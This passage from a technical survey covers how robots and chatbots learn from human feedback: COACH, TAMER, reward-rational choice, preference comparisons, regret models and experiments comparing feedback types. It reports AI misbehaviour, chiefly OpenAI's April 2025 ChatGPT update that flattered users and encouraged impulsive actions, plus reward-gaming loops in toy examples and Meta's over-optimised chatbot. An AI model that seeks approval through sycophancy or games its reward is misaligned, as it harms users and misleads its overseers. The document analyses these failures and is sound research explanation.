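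Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a gap in this argument. The original COACH weights a signal at the tenth step the same as one at the first, although the theorem discounts later visits. COACH therefore behaves as if gamma were 1 and can settle on the wrong policy when gamma is lower. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each signal by gamma^t, where t is the number of steps so far. They prove that E-COACH converges if the person's signal is the task's reward, the advantage, or 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one.

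The proof for right-or-wrong signals assumes that a learner that always acts correctly keeps collecting 1s forever. This fails in the corridor because docking ends the run. With gamma at 0.9, the discounted signals add up to 2.71 for walking straight to the dock and about 5.26 for shuttling back and forth endlessly. E-COACH credits each action with all the signals that follow it, so it could learn to shuttle.

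In a simulated grid, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises long-term reward. They used three kinds of computer-generated feedback.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's reward | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable when signals also reached earlier actions |
| Praise for each right action | Failed by circling | Slightly the best | Good |
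| Advantage | Mostly poor | 29% of trials never improved | The best |

COACH did best with the feedback it was designed for, but it was also usable with the other kinds. In COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely, whereas in TAMER, a reward smaller than predicted can make it less likely. A test on a wheeled robot showed this difference. The trainer first taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted and lowered its estimate for staying.

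### New situations and changed goals

Like TAMER, Advise and COACH teach a policy but no goal. If someone blocks the corridor, the old votes in Advise still favour walking forward. The robot's own experience can easily outweigh two net votes. If that experience puts the probability that forward is best at 0.01, the votes raise it only to 0.14. But ten net votes multiply the odds by about a million, so the robot would keep walking into the obstacle. A COACH robot keeps no votes, but its policy still comes from comments on the old layout. Its designer also cannot safely train on stored comments, as Deep TAMER does, because the trainer was comparing each action with a policy that the robot no longer follows. Griffith and colleagues leave the transfer of advice between tasks to future work.

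One reply is that a policy can carry over to new situations if it depends on features that the old and new situations share. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the COACH robot to approach a ball and turn away when close, and separately to do the same with a cylinder. When they put both objects in the room, it drove back and forth between them. They also taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and rewarded it there. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball. Each of the robot's five behaviours took less than two minutes to train, so a person could retrain it if the goal changed, but someone would have to be there to notice the change. The trainer was also one of the researchers, and the team had designed the robot's visual features by hand around these two objects.

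A learner could instead infer which goal would make the praised actions right. One of the programs in the experiments by Ho and colleagues did a limited version of this. It considered only the 398 of 2,592 possible policies that would be best if each square were worth −1, 0 or +1. People needed longer to train it than the program that considered all 2,592, because it at first treated praise for walking along the path as evidence that the path itself was valuable.

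## Third view: the signal is evidence about what the person wants

On the third view, the person has an objective that the robot cannot observe, and any response the person makes to the robot's behaviour is evidence about that objective. A robot that has inferred the objective can look for another route to the dock on its own if someone blocks the corridor, unlike a robot trained with TAMER or COACH.

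### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) turned this idea into a recipe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The designer lists the options the person had and decides which robot behaviour each option stands for. The model then assumes that people tend to choose options that stand for better behaviour, but make mistakes:

probability of a choice = exp(beta × reward of what the choice stands for) ÷ sum of the same term over all options

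Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the reward is the total for a whole path under the hidden objective. Beta measures the person's reliability and is unrelated to the beta in the drift penalty for language models. When beta is 0 the person chooses at random, and when it is large the person almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best option, and as little else as possible.

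| Signal | Options the person had | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The chosen path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path shown |
| Correction by pushing the robot | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Emergency stop | Stop the robot or leave it alone | Stopping: the path so far, then standing still. Leaving it alone: the whole planned path |
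| Praise or punishment | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": the robot's path. "Bad": the path the person expected |

An emergency stop is both a command and evidence about what the person wants. If someone stops a robot on its way to a dock, the robot won't arrive, so it should infer that what it was about to do was worse to the person than not arriving at all. It can then avoid similar situations, whereas a robot that treated the button only as a command would need someone to press it again.

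The entry for praise follows the evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations. But when the robot does exactly what the person expects, both options stand for the same path, so the formula gives "good" and "bad" a probability of one half each. Real trainers, such as those of the improving virtual dog, do not punish a perfect performance half the time. The model also leaves out the option of saying nothing.

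Jeon and colleagues warn that designers can get the options wrong, because for most signals nobody writes them down. If a person steers the robot with a joystick that cannot make tight turns, but the designer counts tight turns among the options, the robot will infer that the person likes wide turns. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine.

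### From one choice to an objective

Suppose a rug now lies across the corridor. The robot can reach the dock in three steps over the rug or in five steps through a side room. It assigns equal probability to two objectives. Either the person cares only about speed, and each step reduces the reward by 1, or the person also wants a clean rug, and crossing it reduces the reward by another 4.

| | Over the rug | Through the side room |
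|---|---|---|
| Speed only | −3 | −5 |
| Speed and a clean rug | −7 | −5 |

The robot shows the person both paths, and the person picks the side room. With only two options, the general formula becomes

probability of choosing A over B = exp(beta × A) ÷ (exp(beta × A) + exp(beta × B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−beta × (A − B)))

where A and B are the rewards of the two paths. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to fit reward models for chatbots. Only the gap between the rewards matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

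If beta is 1, a person who cared only about speed would pick the side room with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2)), or 0.12. A person who also cared about the rug would pick it with probability 0.88. The robot multiplies its earlier belief in each objective by the corresponding probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its belief that the rug matters rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second answer of the same kind would raise it to 0.98.

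The robot can now use the objective in rooms that nobody has commented on. It will go round a rug there if the detour adds fewer than four steps, and cross it if the detour is longer. Both paths in the comparison end at the dock, so the choice between them gives no evidence about whether the person wants the robot to dock. A demonstration of the side-room path would have given some, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ends elsewhere.

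How far this carries over depends on where the robot learned. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several objectives possible. If every rug in the training house lies on a wooden floor, feedback there can't show which of the two the person wants to protect. They propose teaching in several environments, each chosen to rule out objectives that the others leave open.

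### How comparisons became the standard signal

In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from choices between behaviours, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the approach work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, a policy acted in a simulated world and learned from predicted rewards. The second showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and recorded which one the person judged better. The third fitted a reward network to all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula with each clip scored by the sum of its predicted rewards.

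Christiano and colleagues trained a network to infer hidden rewards that would explain people's choices, whereas TAMER's model predicted a trainer's numerical feedback. The policy then maximised the long-run sum of the inferred rewards, so it could take later consequences into account.

Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per choice, and no task needed more than about five hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, learning from 700 choices came close to learning from the true reward. People's choices were between half as useful and fully as useful as those of a simulated judge who always preferred the clip with more true reward. The exception was the four-legged walker task, where learning from people's choices worked better, apparently because they were told to prefer clips where the robot stood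 upright.

People made 5,500 choices for each of seven Atari games, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the learner beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 choices they made themselves in under an hour.

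Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them, though they did not report a measurement of this. They did test whether the program learned better from comparisons or from scores when a computer supplied both without error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, while neither was consistently better on Atari. The experiment therefore supports using comparisons as training data but does not show how reliably people make them.

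Low cost also helped comparisons spread. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Comparisons have since become so common that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons alone, according to Metz and colleagues.

### When the robot misjudges a person's reliability

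Designers often leave beta at 1 or use one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied how this harms reward learning. In the rug example, suppose the person cares only about speed but is careless, with a true beta of 0.5, and so picks the side room by mistake 27% of the time. After seeing that mistake once, a robot that assumes the right beta will be 73% sure that the rug matters, while one that assumes a beta of 3 will be 99.8% sure.

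Assuming too little reliability does less harm. The robot learns more slowly from a careful person, but it still moves in the right direction. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that if the person never errs, the true objective remains among the best explanations whatever beta the robot assumes. They also prove that if the person does err, the probability the formula gives to the mistaken choice under the true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed beta rises.

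Their remedy is to measure beta by giving the person a known objective, asking for feedback that serves it, and finding the value that best explains the answers. In grid worlds with simulated people, 20 pieces of such feedback were enough for the robot to learn almost as well as if it had known the true beta. The method also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of a path, even though the formula describes neither habit. It did not help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

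Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven real people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons. Measuring beta improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The experiment shows that using one beta for two kinds of feedback can be wrong, but not how large the error usually is, because only seven people took part and the interface was built to make demonstrations hard. Measuring beta also requires people to adopt someone else's objective on request, which Ghosal and colleagues admit may be difficult outside the laboratory.

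When the feedback consists only of comparisons, a wrong beta need not change the best policy, provided nothing else depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling beta has the same effect on the formula as doubling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward network whose scale isn't fixed can therefore compensate for a wrong beta by learning rewards on a different scale. In language-model training, however, the scale matters because larger rewards make the drift penalty relatively weaker.

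The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large, which is false if they sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. Under that assumption, no single answer can shift the odds between two objectives by more than a factor of 19.

### Total reward or regret

A wrong beta leads to a wrong estimate of how often people err. The formula can also rest on a wrong assumption about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the crash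 has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. For a single action,

regret = return of the best policy from here − return after taking this action and then following the best policy

Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 until the robot docks, and gamma is 1. In one clip the robot takes two steps forward from the start, and in the other it bumps into the wall twice. Both clips total −2, so the standard formula predicts that people will be indifferent. The forward steps have no regret, while each bump wastes a step and has a regret of 1. With beta at 1, the regret formula gives a probability of 0.88 that people will prefer the forward steps.

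Regret is the negative of the advantage, measured against the best policy instead of the learner's current one, so it stays the same as the learner improves. Regret would also explain why trainers punished the virtual dog that always took the long route.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare short paths. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people who had understood the task and scored each formula by its average log loss, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, total reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means they typically gave the answers people chose a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret fit the answers better than total reward, but neither formula predicted individual answers well.

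The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret formula led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward formula, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward formula's results. Without that batch, the formula produced policies worse than random movement.

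Under the total-reward formula, even unlimited choices between equally long clips can fail to identify the best policy. If the reward for each step in the corridor changes from -1 to 1, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the formula predicts the same choices, but the best policy is now never to dock. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret, by contrast, always identify the best policies.

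*SP3O* (2026) objects that people would have to know how the whole environment works to judge regret, and it proposes an intermediate formula. Knox and colleagues accept that the regret formula will fit worse where people lack expertise. But it still fitted better in the delivery task, even though they had deliberately made the best route hard to see.

### Why the standard formula often works anyway

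Defenders of the total-reward formula can point to its good results, and Knox's group has offered an explanation for them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward, the program learns the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In the corridor, stepping forward gets 0 and bumping into the wall gets −1. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still walk to the dock, whatever its discount factor. Potential-based shaping produces the same numbers when the potential is a perfect estimate of the best return.

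Numbers learned from comparisons of equally long clips could all be 1.1 too high on every step, because the extra would add the same amount to both clips. Bumping into the wall would then earn 0.1 each time, and a robot that maximised the sum could keep doing it for ever, but one that took the action with the highest number would still step forward. The two kinds of robot performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, whether the best loop's total was positive or negative correctly predicted which robot would do better. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by adding steps after the end of a run, each with a reward of 0, to the clips that people compare.

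Chatbot training largely avoids such loops because developers usually compare single answers and then treat each answer as a separate task, with gamma at 0. This is an arbitrary way to handle a conversation if the score is a total reward, but choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct if the score is an advantage relative to the best policy. The code is the same in both cases. This justification holds only if annotators consider where an answer will lead, and Meta's users apparently did not, since they seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question.

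Another response is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task. When they displayed each path's total reward or regret, people's choices followed the displayed quantity more closely. Displaying these quantities is impossible in practice, since the designer would already need to know the objective. Training people to work out one of the two quantities also changed their choices, in a test with ten people per group. Rewording the question had weaker and less consistent effects.

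The program learned better policies from people trained to judge by regret but comparatively poor ones from people trained to judge by total reward, so following a formula did not always help it learn. When people trained on the delivery task moved on to a different game, those taught total reward still applied it, but those taught regret followed it no more closely than untrained people did and reported more trouble concentrating.

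## Whether the type of feedback changes what is learned

Comparisons became the standard signal because they were easy to collect and people seemed to give them consistently. Neither reason shows that a learner learns more from a comparison than from a rating, a correction or a demonstration. Some theoretical support comes from Larian and colleagues, who prove that comparisons rule out more possible objectives than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration or correction only shows that one path is better than others from the same starting point, whereas a person can also compare paths with different starting points, such as one that starts in the hall and one that starts in the kitchen.

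However, the proof assumes comparisons across all possible paths, and a person can answer only some of these in practice. Some of the objectives that the comparisons rule out would have led to the same behaviour, so ruling them out does not improve the policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether comparisons train better policies.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiment. It used ten simulated environments: six robot bodies that must learn to move, one robot arm task and three driving tasks. A program rather than people produced all the feedback, using the true reward and expert policies already trained on that reward.

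| Type | What the program supplied | How it worked this out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A mark from 1 to 10 for a clip | Sorted the clips' total rewards into ten equal bands |
| Comparisons | The better of two clips | Picked the higher total and left out near-ties |
| Corrections | A better clip from the same starting point | Ran several expert policies and kept the best result if it beat the original |
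| Demonstrations | The expert clips without the originals | Treated them as better than random behaviour |
| Descriptions | A score for a group of similar moments | Averaged the true reward over the group |
| Descriptive preferences | The better of two such groups | Picked the higher average |

Each dataset held 10,000 clips of up to 50 time steps, or 10,000 groups of moments. The clips came from policies at many stages of training, so they included clumsy and skilled behaviour. For every environment, Metz and colleagues generated five datasets and fitted a separate reward model to each type of feedback. They then froze each reward model, trained a new policy on its predictions and averaged the results over five random seeds.

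When the feedback contained no errors, policies trained with some feedback types matched the experts in three environments. In others, such as the Swimmer and Ant robots, policies trained on the learned rewards did clearly worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in Swimmer. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and Metz and colleagues see this as a challenge to the belief that comparisons are superior.

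Descriptions probably did better partly because the feedback was simulated. Each description gives the learner the average true reward for a set of nearly identical moments, so 10,000 of them are effectively a sampled table of the reward function. A rating gives 50 steps a single score, chosen from ten possible values, and the reward model has to infer which steps earned it. A person could hardly supply such descriptions, since they would have to score thousands of combinations of joint positions and motor forces. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice.

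Reducing the amount of feedback hurt learners trained on ratings and descriptions noticeably more than those trained on comparisons. This matters because people rarely give 10,000 answers, and Christiano's contractors made only 700 choices for each robot task. But the test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions, because Metz and colleagues made the smaller datasets by dropping items from the full ones, without redrawing the bands and groups to suit the smaller number.

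To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards behind the feedback, trying to disturb every type by a comparable amount. Descriptions were again the most robust. As the noise grew, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons diverged most from the true reward. The noise often harmed policies less than reward models, and moderate noise sometimes even improved the policies, especially with corrections. They suspect that the noise mainly scrambles pairs of similar quality, so the reward model relies more on pairs that clearly differ.

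Real people's errors may differ from the simulated ones. People also click the wrong button or misunderstand the task, and these mistakes affect clear cases as well as close ones. For demonstrations, the program added noise to the recorded positions and actions, whereas a human who made a mistake would have ended up in a different position. The experiment therefore shows how equal amounts of artificial noise affect each type of feedback, but people could be much noisier when giving one type than another.

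### Good policies from poor copies of the reward

Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward model matched the true reward and how well the resulting policy performed. Reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward least closely, since the program took this feedback from expert behaviour and not directly from the reward. With the Humanoid robot, policies came close to expert performance, particularly when they learned from demonstrations, even though the reward models had a low correlation with the true reward. With Ant, the correlation was high but the policies were still poor.

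Both outcomes are possible even in the corridor. The true reward is 10 for stepping onto the dock and 0 for the other five combinations of square and action. If gamma is 0.9 and one robot learns the advantages under the best policy instead of this reward, every forward step gets 0 and stepping back gets −0.81, −1.71 or −1.9, depending on the square. Across the six combinations, these numbers correlate at only 0.41 with the true reward, but a robot that maximises them walks straight to the dock.

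A second robot learns the true reward exactly, except that it also assigns 1 point to bumping into the wall. Its learned rewards have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true ones. But under the learned rewards, bumping into the wall forever is worth 10 and walking to the dock is worth only 8.1, so the robot never leaves the starting square.

Checking reward models against known rewards can give the wrong answer about which type of feedback works best. Correlation measures how well the predicted and known rewards agree overall, but the policy depends on which action ranks highest in each state. A new policy may also visit states that the recorded clips do not cover, where the reward model's predictions are guesses. A designer who wants to compare types of feedback therefore has to train policies and observe how they behave.

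### Averaging the six reward models

Metz and colleagues also combined all six types of feedback by putting the reward models' predictions on a common scale and averaging them. In a second version, each reward model consisted of several sub-models, and a prediction counted for more when its sub-models agreed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the ensemble matched the best single type and clearly beat the average one. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse.

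Preliminary trials with HalfCheetah suggest that an average can fail when it includes a weak type of feedback. Corrections were the weakest type in those trials, and every pair of types that left them out trained a better policy than either type in the pair alone. The combination of four types that included corrections did relatively poorly. This evidence is tentative because the trials used a simpler set-up with feedback on single steps, and each result came from only four runs. Weighting by agreement did not solve the problem, perhaps because sub-models can agree and still be wrong.

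### What a simulated person leaves out

The simulated judge rated clips by total reward, although the people in the delivery experiment by Knox and colleagues tended to judge by regret. Metz and colleagues also explored a judge that used something close to regret, measured against an expert's expected results, but for most of the moving robots its judgements were almost the same as those based on total reward. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people judge by something other than total reward.

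People's judgments sometimes depart from the total reward. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tie-breaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to runs with similar totals, which a simulated judge would not do, but policies trained on their ratings performed only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones. This result is encouraging for the use of simulated feedback, but it covers only ratings on two simple tasks.

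A simulation also makes every type of feedback equally easy to give. The program could demonstrate a humanoid's walk 10,000 times, but a person controlling its joints by hand could not do it at all. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes the related point that simulated experiments cannot show whether real users can give the robot useful guidance through different forms of feedback.

### Good or bad, or a mark out of ten

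*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of evaluative feedback from 90 online workers, who judged a robot arm that was trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a mark from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Unknown to the workers, the second hundred clips repeated the first, so the researchers could check whether each person rated the same clip consistently.

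| Feedback | Same answer both times | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Mark from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| Mark from 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Mark from 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Marks look very unreliable if only exact matches count as agreement. If a difference of two points also counts, they are about as consistent as "good" or "bad". The looser standard alone does not explain this, since random marks would agree much less often. The comparison is only approximate, though, because the last column assumes that people pick every answer equally often, and people who stick to a narrow part of the scale would agree with themselves more often by chance.

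Marks also varied more than "good" or "bad" answers, both during the task and between people. Between the two halves, 27 of the 45 people who gave marks changed their pattern of answers significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 who answered "good" or "bad". On average, a person's marks differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for "good" or "bad" answers. Pooling marks from many people without adjusting for these habits would therefore mix several scales. Giving marks took hardly any longer, with both groups averaging just under 30 minutes for the whole task.

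Yu and colleagues also checked how well the answers tracked the quantities that TAMER, Advise-style policy shaping and COACH are designed to learn. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback for any of the three. The two kinds may still differ, but this result does not support the common worry that marks are too noisy to learn from.

Their remedy for the noise is a filter called STEADY, short for Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics. It sorts each person's marks into a positive and a negative pile, without assuming that the dividing line is at 5:

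1. The first 20 marks go into the positive pile if they are above the person's average and into the negative pile otherwise.
2. Each later mark goes into whichever pile leaves the two further apart.
3. Marks far from the opposite pile count for more, and marks between the two piles count for less.
4. If a new mark could plausibly belong to either pile, the program also moves the lowest positive mark and the highest negative mark across, which reduces the overlap.

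Suppose a generous rater's positive pile holds marks of 9, 10 and 10, the negative pile holds 5 and 6, and the next mark is 7. Adding the 7 to the positive pile would leave the two averages 3.5 points apart, while adding it to the negative pile would leave them about 3.7 apart. STEADY chooses the larger gap, so it treats the 7 as mild criticism, whereas a program that counted every mark above 5 as praise would treat it as praise.

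To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER robot on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real arm. They scored each run with the task's own reward, which could range from −50 to 14. Robots trained on marks with STEADY scored an average of 4.22 points higher than robots trained on "good" or "bad", and 5.12 points higher than robots trained on marks from which the program had only subtracted 5. The marks therefore did slightly worse than "good" or "bad" when STEADY wasn't used.

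The extra detail in a mark was useful only once the program interpreted the mark relative to the person who gave it. Yu and colleagues did not test whether a comparable filter would have helped the two-way answers too. They also tested only one very simple task, with half an hour of feedback per person.

### Three rewards for a robot in a shopping mall

Changing the question people are asked can matter more than changing the scale on which they answer it. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a small talking robot next to the floor map of a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted with visitors in more than 1,400 encounters. Its program could choose among six settings, which combined three speaking speeds with either concise or detailed answers.

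The researchers trained it with three definitions of success. In one condition, the visitor had to rate the conversation at least 6 out of 7. In another, the conversation had to end with thanks or a goodbye. In the third, the visitor had to speak at least twice. Visitors entered their ratings on a tablet, while three of the researchers watched by video and voted on the other two outcomes.

For each setting, the program kept an estimate of the chance of success and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. Before every conversation, it drew a random value from each of the six estimates and used the setting with the highest value. This method, Thompson sampling, favours settings that have worked but still tries those with little data. Each definition of success had its own run of 480 conversations, though data problems left 467 usable in the run that rewarded longer exchanges.

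| Definition of success | Setting the robot used most | Setting with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 6 or 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of conversations) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| Thanks or goodbye | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| Visitor spoke at least twice | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

The contrast is sharpest for fast, detailed speech. It kept visitors talking in 70 of 117 conversations, but the robot used it in eight conversations under the goodbye rule, and none of them ended with thanks or a farewell. An operator who rewarded long exchanges would end up with a robot that talks fast and at length, or slowly and briefly, whereas rewarding clean endings would make fast, detailed speech very rare.

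Several of the other differences are too small to rely on. Under the goodbye rule, fast, concise speech succeeded 38.6% of the time, almost as often as the winning setting. Each definition had only one run, and the runs did not all take place at the same time with the same visitors. Song and colleagues also saw signs that the best setting depends on the situation. Normal-speed detailed speech and fast concise speech were worse at keeping a conversation going in a crowd, but the researchers tested many such combinations, and some were too rare to estimate.

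The experiment changes two things at once. A rating is a visitor's judgement, while thanks and second remarks are events that someone else records, and each is at best a rough sign of satisfaction. The experiment shows that the choice of signal can change a robot's behaviour in public, but not that a robot learns something different from a rating than from, say, a comparison when the people giving them are trying to express the same wish.

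### Ratings from the users of chatbots

The developer of a deployed chatbot does not control which users react, when or why. One example is the heart reactions from which Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. For its AI characters, Meta tried to predict five signals: whether a user would continue within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions of a thumbs up and of continuing agreed well with the reward model built from annotators' choices, and they seemed to be sound measures of existing chatbots.

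Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided not to maximise them, and not only because users seldom reward clarifying questions and often reward friendly endings.

Praise was also more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, than in others, such as requests for images. A predictor can therefore predict praise by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning much about the quality of the answer. Suppose users praised 4% of answers in one kind and 1% in the other. A predictor that always output those two rates would be right on average but useless for choosing between two answers to the same request. Finally, the predictors put too much weight on how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

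Asking someone to choose between two answers to the same request would remove these last two faults, because both answers share the same conversation. An isolated thumbs up mixes praise for the answer with how the person felt about the whole conversation, so the type of feedback does affect what a chatbot can learn in this respect. Choosing between answers would not, however, remove people's preference for flattery.

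But comparisons are noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers for how engaging they were. When the test used one annotator's choice per pair, an untrained reward model predicted that choice 59% of the time, and trained models of the same kind did so 59% to 60% of the time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised the accuracy from 67% to about 71%. Individual choices were so inconsistent that they hid this improvement. They were still good enough for training, since reward models trained on them did about as well as those trained only on unanimous choices.

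Using annotators' choices did not protect Meta from over-optimising either. The version that lost engagement had scored very well on user conversations but won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal ones. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap between the two results as a warning sign.

Some habits do not come from the feedback. In one test, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, so it could not reward them. The chatbot's average use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Researchers need to rule out such causes before attributing a chatbot's behaviour to a type of feedback.

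### The sycophantic ChatGPT of April 2025

This difficulty also applies to the best-known failure that involved user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a ChatGPT update whose training included a reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

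Before the release, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns, and now calls this the wrong decision.

The measures in OpenAI's live tests normally include thumbs up and thumbs down, users' side-by-side choices, and usage patterns. A chatbot that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people could therefore do well both in training and in the test meant to catch its faults. The experts' unease came from a different kind of judgement, which is probably why it conflicted with the live test results. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the user data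 look good.

It remains unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed, because the update also changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI attributes the problem to their combination. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but it doesn't describe a version trained with every change except the thumbs reward, which would have been the obvious way to measure that reward's effect.

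Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, which is a problem of timing as much as of type.

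### What a decisive comparison would need

To settle whether the type of feedback matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to give different types of feedback toward the same objective, such as a set of delivery rules. They would then train a separate policy on each person's feedback and score it on that objective in situations the person had not seen. Yu and colleagues did part of this, but only for two kinds of rating and one task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses a similar measure for demonstrations on a real robot arm, fitting a reward to each participant's demonstrations and then scoring the movements selected by that reward.

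Everyone should also get the same amount of time rather than give the same number of answers, because a person can make dozens of comparisons in the time it takes to prepare one good demonstration. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten experienced users 21 minutes with each of two ways of collecting comparisons.

In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) list influences on the quality of feedback other than task and time: the learner's progress, the person's knowledge and personality, and the mental effort involved. They built an interface that lets researchers collect ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions in one experiment.

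The hardest part is separating the effect of the feedback type from the effect of how the system interprets it. In the button-pressing experiment, the same marks did worse than "good" or "bad" under one interpretation and better under another. A fair test would therefore train on each type under several interpretations, for instance treating ratings as rewards, as comments on current behaviour and as evidence about an objective. If one type did best under all of them and on several tasks, its advantage would come from what people put into the signal. If the ranking changed with the interpretation, designers would do better to work on how their systems interpret feedback than on which type they collect.

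## Whether to judge each step, the end result or the later consequences

People take a moment to press "good", and by then a fast robot has started its next action. A program that credited the signal to whatever the robot was doing when it arrived would often reward the wrong action. Longer delays cause the same problem. For example, a supervisor may grab the wheel seconds after a car began to drift, and a shopper may find out only after delivery whether a chatbot gave good advice.

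### Reaction time

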